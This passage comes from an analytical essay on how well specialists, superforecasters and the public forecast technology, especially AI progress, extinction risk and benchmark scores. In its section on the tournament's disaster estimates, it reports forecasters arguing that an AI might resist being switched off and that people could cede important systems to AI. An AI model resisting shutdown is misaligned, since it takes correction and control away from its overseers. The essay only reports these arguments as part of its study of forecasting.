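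Specialists' knowledge may be more useful for judging what they can observe now than for estimating a cost in 2035. Mueller and colleagues asked specialists to rate how complex each type of geothermal plant was and how much it had to be adapted to its site. Technologies that score high on these measures have tended to have lower learning rates. The specialists rated a newer type of plant, which fractures hot rock to let water through, as more complex than existing plants and about as much in need of adaptation. The researchers concluded that its costs are unlikely to fall quickly worldwide, though they could in some countries. The checklist that Tetlock's team proposed for nuclear weapons also relies on what specialists can observe now. Too few of the new plants exist to check the conclusion about their costs.

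Even with a learning rate available, a forecaster has to decide what experience to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines this choice for electrolysers, where a forecaster can pool all types and countries into a single curve or give each its own. Defensible choices produced very different cost projections from the same learning rate. Using Wright's law for a young technology therefore also requires judgment, for example about whether a Chinese factory's experience will lower costs at a European one.

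## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The energy studies compared specialists only with formulas. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and people with proven forecasting records the same questions. Its tournament was mainly about existential risk, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or ruin its long-term prospects, but many of the shorter-range questions were about technology, such as how fast AI would improve at mathematics and what clean hydrogen would cost.

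The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. Some of the institute's later posts swap these two numbers, but that can't be right because 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk. About 30 of the specialists worked on AI and about ten on nuclear risk, while others studied pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general.

### Four stages and three kinds of prize

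Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed the institute's research director about how the tournament worked. The tournament ran from June to October and had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with specialist teams. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Throughout the tournament, participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasons.

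All participants answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe. Each also received a random selection of the 45 shorter-range questions and could choose to answer more.

The economist Matt Clancy explains in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) that the institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. Participants also voted for the teammates who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash.

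Prizes for accuracy don't work for questions about 2100, especially questions about human extinction. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted the median forecasts of the superforecasters and the specialists, and those whose predictions came closest scored best. If the superforecasters' median was 0.4% and the specialists' was 3%, someone who predicted 0.5% and 4% would beat someone who predicted 2% for both.

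Reciprocal scoring has a similar weakness to scoring people by their agreement with the crowd, since it rewards knowing what others think. Superforecasters did better at it than specialists, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted specialists equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and had often discussed forecasts with one another, which may explain their advantage.

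### A near-tie on 38 questions

By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a total that probably counts each date within a question separately. It published the results in its newsletter as *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. A gap of that size separates the median forecaster from one at about the 57th percentile. Specialists answering questions in their own field scored almost the same as superforecasters.

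Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Experts also easily beat numerate laypeople in the British COVID-19 survey. But the tournament's participants had four months, teammates and cash prizes, so the gap reflects effort as well as ability and knowledge.

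Individual participants did not beat either simple baseline, "no change" or a continued trend. These baselines did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. "No change" can't have done well on the questions about AI, where scores rose sharply, so its overall result depends on how many questions of each kind the organisers included.

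Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is like moving from the 50th to the 84th percentile. This was a much bigger gain than choosing one group over the other could have produced. But there was only weak evidence that the median forecasts were more accurate than predicting no change, and they were not more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

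Superforecasters and specialists worked in the same teams for much of the tournament, so superforecasters could use what the specialists knew and specialists could copy the superforecasters' methods. The scores therefore probably compare two groups that had already learned from each other, and the tie doesn't show that specialist knowledge was useless. Karger said that too few people had given early forecasts on the shorter-range questions to measure how much their forecasts changed.

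### Four AI results

The groups differed more on AI. The institute looked at the probability that each group had given to what eventually happened on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI models, and in one mathematics competition. Higher numbers are better:

| Test | What it involves | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from high-school maths contests, each with an exact answer | 21.4% | 9.3% |
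| MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary maths to law and medicine | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance by an AI in 2025, in the leading contest for high-school students | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | | 24.6% | 9.7% |

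The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. Shortly before the July 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that no AI system had yet reached the gold-medal standard. Days later, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

Both groups underestimated AI, but the specialists gave each result between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four results weren't independent, because all of them depended on language models improving faster than most people expected. If we count them as a single surprise, the evidence favours the specialists' forecasts by a factor of about 2 to 4. Treating the results as independent and multiplying the ratios would overstate this as about 65.

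The specialists may not have expected very different AI progress either. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the original results, quotes the institute's finding that the groups differed little or not at all in their forecasts of AI's 2030 scores on the same three benchmarks. The specialists may have expected similar typical scores but allowed more room for a surprise, as the more accurate wind experts did. That would show good judgment about uncertainty, but not knowledge of how fast AI would improve.

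The specialists also seem to have forecast AI spending more accurately. The median superforecaster predicted that the most expensive training run by 2024 would cost $35 million, while the median specialist predicted about $65 million. According to a 2023 leak, GPT-4 cost $63 million to train. Karger expected both forecasts to prove too low, the superforecasters' by more.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, wrote that many of them suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. His account suggests they were more sceptical because they relied on a base rate, the long record of failed predictions of human-level AI. That record covered AI in general, though, and extending the recent trend in benchmark scores might have led to a different answer. Superforecasters also underestimated progress on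 AI benchmarks by the widest margin in a separate contest between 2021 and 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the specialists were further off. The forecasts covered the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, using the electrolysers discussed in the last section, and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove directly from the air.

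| Outcome in 2024 | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, megatonnes per year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The specialists' hydrogen forecast was $4.00 too low and the superforecasters' was $3.00 too low. On carbon capture, the specialists forecast 60 times the actual amount and the superforecasters 32 times. The superforecasters were closer on both questions, but neither group's hydrogen forecast was accurate enough to be much help to a company planning to buy hydrogen in 2024.

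These forecasts are also a reason not to generalize too much from solar panels and wind turbines. In 2022, direct air capture was still a tiny industry, and its output depended on whether a few planned plants opened on time.

### Were the specialists optimistic about their own fields?

In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate in AI, where progress was faster than almost everyone expected, but less accurate in climate technology, where it was slower than expected. One explanation is that people are more likely to work on a technology if they are optimistic about it.

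The groups differed in the same way on other questions. Specialists expected an AI system to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, while superforecasters expected it by 2050. In 2020, vaccine specialists also seem to have expected a COVID-19 vaccine sooner than superforecasters did, although the two groups answered different questions a month apart.

But the specialists underestimated progress in AI, and in 2015 wind specialists underestimated how quickly costs would fall. If a government had automatically marked down specialists' forecasts to correct for enthusiasm, it would have improved their estimates of hydrogen costs but made their AI forecasts worse.

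The evidence that specialists were especially optimistic about their own field is weak, at least for AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports forecasts by AI specialists alongside those of all the specialists. The tournament asked when an AI would meet a list of conditions, including passing a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a person. The median date was 2046 both for the nine AI specialists who answered and for all the specialists, a group of about 24. The superforecasters' median was 2060.

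In a survey after the tournament, 23 AI specialists gave a median 20% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as much, would arrive by 2070. The median was 25% for all 59 specialists and 13% for superforecasters. If working on AI made people optimistic about it, the AI specialists should have given a higher figure than their colleagues in other fields, but they gave a slightly lower one.

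It seems more likely that the main difference was between superforecasters and the kind of specialist who joins such a tournament. The caution that works on short-range political questions would have helped superforecasters on carbon capture and hurt them on AI. The specialists may also have been unusually willing to expect dramatic change, since they had volunteered to spend months discussing existential risk. We can't separate these explanations with a handful of results from two fields, but both suggest that the near-tie depended on the mix of questions. More questions about AI would probably have favoured the specialists, and more about climate technology would probably have favoured the superforecasters.

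### How likely was disaster?

The groups disagreed much more about the long run. They gave these median forecasts for AI, according to Hadshar:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
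| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

AI specialists put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as superforecasters did. Nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at about 0.5%, compared with superforecasters' 0.07%. The groups gave nearly the same chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, about 0.004%. Unlike nuclear war and advanced AI, asteroid strikes have a long record from which to calculate a base rate.

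The more worried forecasters argued that AI safety research was falling behind AI development, that people would give AI control of important systems for efficiency, and that an AI might resist being switched off. The less worried ones expected regulation and safety research to work. They also said that killing everyone would be very hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to go after them.

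The disagreement was only partly about when powerful AI would arrive. In the later survey, assuming AGI by 2070 raised superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI specialists' estimate from 2% to 6%. The specialists' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and six times with it.

The gap narrowed a little over four months of argument. Before any discussion, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 6% among AI specialists and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Karger warned against making too much of this change, because other things were happening at the time, and the ratio between the groups fell only from 12 to 8. When the institute contacted some of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most didn't want to change their answers.

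The format may have discouraged people from changing their minds. McCluskey thought the organisers spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions instead of focusing mostly on a few central disagreements. Another participant, commenting under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled spending 90 minutes on one early pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered the details clearly.

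### The public's answers and the size of small numbers

Several hundred members of the public also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median was 2%, between the medians of the two groups in the tournament. The institute then showed them a list of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, with the probability of each, and asked again. Their median fell by a factor of about 600,000, to one in 30 million.

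This experiment suggests that many people who say "2%" mean only that something is very unlikely. The new figure may be no better, because in a follow-up some people chose the lowest number on whatever list they saw. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on specialists, who mostly had settled views, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this by the time of the 2024 interview. Such an effect would matter because a specialist who moved from 3% to 0.3% would nearly agree with the superforecasters.

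Educated members of the public scored far worse than tournament participants on questions with known answers, yet their first estimates of extinction risk would have fit among the participants' own. We can therefore also infer little about people's forecasting accuracy from a sensible-looking estimate of a distant risk.

### Did the more accurate forecasters see less risk?

The institute found that the correlations between short-range accuracy, measured on the first 38 questions, and estimates of the various long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate people had mostly given low estimates of risk, or mostly high ones, that would have been some reason to trust their view of 2100.

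A modest link between accuracy and views on risk could still exist. Each accuracy score was based on a limited number of questions, and all the participants were fairly good forecasters, so measurement error and range restriction may have hidden the link.

Before the scoring, Karger expected an unclear result because forecasters who disagreed about risk had given similar answers to most of the short-range questions. Someone who correctly predicted the cost of a training run in 2024 might still know nothing about how governments will respond to powerful AI in 2060.

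Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering reason for the lack of convergence. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. The researchers think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. But people could also show the same pattern because they sincerely believe that AI will be safe until it becomes very powerful. Sceptics' forecasts about the distant future can't soon be proved wrong either.

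Forecasters who did best at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' opinions, gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, AI specialists put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24% and superforecasters at 0.088%. Only five AI specialists were in that top fifth, and there isn't enough evidence to say whether people who are better at predicting others' opinions are also better at predicting the distant future.

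### Who the AI specialists were

The most serious limit on the tournament's AI results is how few AI specialists answered some questions. Only five forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed by a given year, so the median was just the middle person's answer. Only five estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and their median was 25%. When 23 AI specialists answered that question in the survey after the tournament, the median was 5%. The superforecasters' median rose only from 2.75% with 34 people to 3% with 78.

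It's also unclear how much the AI specialists knew about machine learning. McCluskey said he hadn't noticed anyone in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in it, and thought the organisers had chosen specialists because they had a respectable publication on one of the risks. He saw only a small fraction of the participants. If the other specialists had similar backgrounds, the tournament compared superforecasters with people who wrote about AI, and engineers who trained large models might have forecast the benchmarks more accurately.

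The people who finished were also unusual. According to figures from the institute's original report, cited by commenters under its announcement, 51% of specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction from AI seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Selection could also have worked in the other direction. Karger suspected that some of the most worried specialists were too busy trying to prevent a disaster to take part, and three superforecasters told him they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks.

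The next set of questions closes in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1%, and the five AI specialists put it at 9%.

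## Forecasts of AI progress checked against what happened

The tournament produced only a handful of AI results, but AI changes so quickly that many forecasts from 2024 and 2025 are already easy to check. Benchmark scores and company revenues come out every few weeks, so forecasters can find out within a year whether they were close. The forecasters also differed in expertise. Some build AI systems, some run AI companies or follow news about them closely, and others are biologists, economists, or people with good forecasting records on unrelated subjects.

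### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, the group that found the mistake in the 2012 study of AI predictions, has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading machine learning conferences several times since 2016. It asks them about human-level AI and about when AI will reach particular milestones, such as writing a school essay.

AI researchers' median forecasts from 2016 for AI milestones have a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. That is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every milestone a 50% chance. A forecaster who gave 54% to whichever outcome occurred would also score 0.21. Nobody asked generalists to forecast the same milestones in 2016, so we can't tell whether knowing the field helped, but it wasn't enough to make the forecasts accurate.

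The researchers' dates for human-level AI have also moved a lot. In 2022, their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so some revision was reasonable. But many of these researchers worked on the technology behind ChatGPT, and a 13-year shift in one year suggests that the 2022 forecast hadn't allowed for much of what they could already see coming. Some of the change may also reflect who answered, because the 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two and had about four times as many participants.

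The wording of the question mattered even more. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date was 2047 for machines doing every task and 2116 for machines doing all occupations. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them, so the 69-year gap can't reflect a belief about technology. Perhaps "every task" made people think of the tasks AI was already learning, while "all occupations" made them think of surgeons and plumbers.

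The method of combining answers adds more uncertainty. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and combined the curves into one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps depend on judgement calls. A reader who sees only "2047" can't tell how much it depends on those choices.

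### When would AI solve a famous maths problem?

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers also estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved ones, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The researchers' median date was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, but AI now seems to have solved a long-standing open problem.

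In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids and was one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. The solution seems to be correct, though formal validation could take several years. The researchers had expected a solution like this to take about thirty years, but it took 21 months. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

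Other forecasters did better, but still not well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from AI specialists whom the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. Metaculus (2024) asked its users a stricter question, which requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, so it will be settled later.

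| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | Median date about 2054 |
| Median specialist on the panel | 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Benjamin Todd, a panel member | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |
| 17 Metaculus users, stricter question | June 2026 | Median date December 2035, 26.5% before 2030 |

If the solution holds up, the median specialist's forecast of 10% will have a Brier score of 1.62, on a scale where 0 is best and 2 is worst. The superforecasters and members of the public on the panel gave similar answers to the specialists, so neither knowledge of AI nor a good forecasting record made much difference to the forecasts. The computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers among the specialists also largely agreed with one another.

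The median specialist's forecast was close to a simple base rate. Mathematicians had solved one problem in 25 years, and at that rate the chance of solving at least one more within *t* years would be 1 − e^(−*t*/25). In mid-2025 that gave about 10% by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2030. The match may be a coincidence, but the specialists' forecast would have been reasonable if mathematicians had been working without AI. Like the usual vaccine timetable in 2020, the base rate failed because the process behind it had changed.

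Panel members who gave higher chances often relied on inside information. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems and would need a year or a year and a half. People later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Murphy and colleagues found that panel members with low forecasts mostly ignored this statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Hassabis's forecast was about two months too early, and the solution came from OpenAI, not DeepMind.

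Todd attributes his own 7% forecast to two mistakes. He hadn't expected AI to master existing maths benchmarks so quickly, and he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. He names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. When Schmidt made that prediction in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". One correct prediction doesn't show that Schmidt is a good forecaster, since we are hearing about it because it came true.

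### What AI enthusiasts expected of 2025

AI researchers specialise in building AI, and many pay little attention to how fast the whole field is moving. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people who do follow the field's overall progress to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

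Most of the 421 respondents found the survey through the social network X or AI Digest's newsletter. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. The respondents were therefore junior by the usual standards of expertise, but they followed the subject closely. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, much sooner than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did.

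| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
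| FrontierMath | Extremely hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of "no change" would have missed by 40. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey. o3's reported scores were 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so people who answered later had a better starting point. Even so, forecasting a rise from 24% to 40% in a year meant expecting much more progress.

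The respondents' largest error on a benchmark was on hacking. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations they gave and found two likely reasons. Some thought the test was hard and did not extrapolate the recent trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

Respondents did worse on questions about the wider world. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI considered whether people had confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, but only two of the 33 written explanations clearly did so. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was also out of date, because the OpenAI part came from August 2024, and the correct figure for the end of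 2024 was about $6.4 billion. However, many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times.

The respondents expected 2% of Americans to call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. People who think about a technology every day may overestimate how much others think about it.

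People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher forecasts for the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. The later group did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away, though he does not expect slow progress on benchmarks. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to views about the distant future.

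Of the 421 people, Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests on many subjects, came 14th. These are only two individual results.

### A panel of specialists, superforecasters and the public

AI Digest's respondents chose themselves, so the survey can't show how they compare with more established experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was meant to address this problem. By the end of its first three surveys, 339 specialists had taken part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute found them through citation counts, conference papers, company staff lists and similar records. It added 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it weighted to match the US population.

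The panel gets five or six questions roughly every month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, each person gives a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. Specialists typically spent 44 minutes on each survey, superforecasters 90 and members of the public 29. Specialists receive about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83, and everyone can win prizes for accuracy.

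The specialists who responded did not fully represent the people the institute invited. People connected with effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Reweighting the answers to correct for this hardly changed them. But if the laboratory staff who answered knew less about unreleased models than those who didn't, reweighting can't recover the missing knowledge.

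One question asked what share of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. This is a forecast of opinion, like the reciprocal scoring in the 2022 tournament, so it can't be scored as a forecast of AI. Specialists gave "rapid" 23% on average, which Murphy and colleagues describe as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that no one will.

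The institute doesn't seem to have published overall accuracy scores for the panel yet, but several results are already in.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | Specialists 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro | Specialists 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
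| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Specialists 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most of the panel 4% | 5.7% |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the specialists' 2030 forecast almost as soon as they had made it. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the best score at the end of 2025. The organisers keep replacing the problems, so the two sources may be using different ones, or different models.

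This result is less dramatic than it looks because the test is so small. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the hard part had only 15 problems. The forecast of 14% amounted to about two of them. When the panel answered, each of the four best models had solved one problem, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the jump from one to five exaggerates how much the technology as a whole had improved.

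The measure of task length comes from METR, a research group that tests AI models. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for the hardest software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that the panel made between 20 April and 11 May 2026, starting from a best result of 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result had already reached the public's forecast for the end of the year and was less than half an hour short of the other two groups' forecasts.

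The panel also forecast when this figure would reach eight hours, with a median of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for specialists and 2037 for the public. One panel member had estimated in 2025 that these task lengths were growing by between four and ten times a year. If growth continued at the low end of that range, a model that can do 3.1-hour tasks in May 2026 would be followed by one that can do eight-hour tasks around January 2027, well before any group's median.

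These early results favour anyone who expected fast progress, because we can identify forecasts that were too low sooner than those that were too high. If AI passes a forecast for 2030 in 2026, we know at once that the forecast was too low. If a forecast is too high, we have to wait until 2030 to be sure. The panel's forecasts of drugs and self-driving taxis, for example, might turn out to be too optimistic, but we wouldn't know for years.

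### Specialists, superforecasters and the public compared

Specialists on the panel disagreed more within their groups than between them, and the groups seldom differed significantly. On questions that let people express uncertainty, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between individual specialists and the other half from the width of each person's own range. A quarter of specialists gave AI at least an 81% chance of helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. Someone seeking a forecast about AI would therefore gain little by choosing economists over computer scientists, or the reverse, but could gain much more by finding the right individuals.

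The clearest difference was between specialists and the public. Murphy and colleagues compared 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress. The public expected less progress than the specialists on 71% of them and more on 21%. Specialists have already proved too cautious about FrontierMath and AI's use at work, and the public was even more cautious. Knowledge of the subject seems to have helped here, as it did in the COVID-19 surveys.

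General forecasting skill made less difference. The institute had accuracy scores from other studies for some members of the public, so Murphy and colleagues compared the AI forecasts of the more and less accurate people. They found no consistent difference in how much progress the two groups expected. At least among laypeople, then, better general forecasters were no more likely to anticipate how fast AI would advance.

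Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than specialists in the first surveys, but they have since moved closer to the specialists' view. In 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked about AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 for specialists, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Superforecasters revised their view about twice as much as specialists did. The habit of revising made them accurate in the Good Judgment Project, but it is less useful to someone who needed the right answer in 2025.

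### Why the FrontierMath forecasts were so low

FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The best score rose from 2% in December 2024 to 94% in September 2026, and almost every published forecast was too low. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, expected 32% by the end of 2026. He blames part of his mistake on thinking in percentage points. He now argues that on a benchmark where progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

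This works while scores are low, but a score above 50% can't double. Using odds avoids this problem. The odds are the share of problems a model solves divided by the share it doesn't, so a score of 50% gives odds of 1 and a score of 75% gives odds of 3. If the odds double at a steady rate, the score rises slowly at first, quickly through the middle, and slowly again as it nears 100%.

| Date | Best score | Odds | Doublings since the row above |
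|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2% | 0.02 | |
| Mid-2025, when the panel started | 19% | 0.23 | 3.5 |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | 0.69 | 1.5 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 15.7 | 4.5 |

The median specialist forecast that the score would rise from 19% to 75% by the end of 2030. That gain of 56 percentage points looks bold, but it implies an enormous slowdown when measured in odds (the score divided by its shortfall from 100%). The odds had just doubled 3.5 times in about seven months, and reaching 75% required only 3.7 more doublings in five and a half years. It's doubtful that many panel members expected progress to slow that much.

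At the end of 2025, an odds-based trend would also have given a better forecast than a straight line. The odds had doubled about five times that year, and nine more months at that rate gives a score of about 90% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%. A straight line through the same two scores gives about 70%.

The result of extending a trend also depends on where the trend starts. Using only the trend since mid-2025 would have given 77% from the odds and 73% from a straight line, both well below the actual score. The panel's forecast was low on any scale, because a straight line from December 2024 through the panel's starting score passes 100% in 2028. Many members must have expected a slowdown that didn't happen. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the faster and the slower trend.

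Extrapolating a benchmark's odds can also make a forecast too optimistic. Some of AI Digest's respondents expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to rise quickly towards 90% because they were on the steep part of the curve, but they reached only 80.9%. Epoch AI estimates that between 5 and 10% of the benchmark's questions are flawed, and all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the questions. If the highest achievable score on a benchmark is below 100%, its odds stop doubling earlier than the formula implies.

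### Company leaders and the "AI 2027" scenario

In October 2026, Todd compared how well several groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI specialists did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

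The order of the first groups agrees with the 2022 tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute found that specialists were less surprised than superforecasters by AI's results on the Olympiad, MATH and MMLU. The finding about company leaders is less certain. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the "loudest" public predictions, had settled five predictions by September 2026 and judged four wrong. Three of those four came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

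Both accounts could be right. The website counts a prediction as wrong if it misses its date, while Todd asks how late it was. The same difference affected the audits of Ray Kurzweil's predictions. The website's sample is also tilted towards failures, because predictions of the fastest progress have the earliest deadlines and are judged first. Company leaders have better information than almost anyone about unreleased models, but they also have investors to impress and face no penalty for being wrong.

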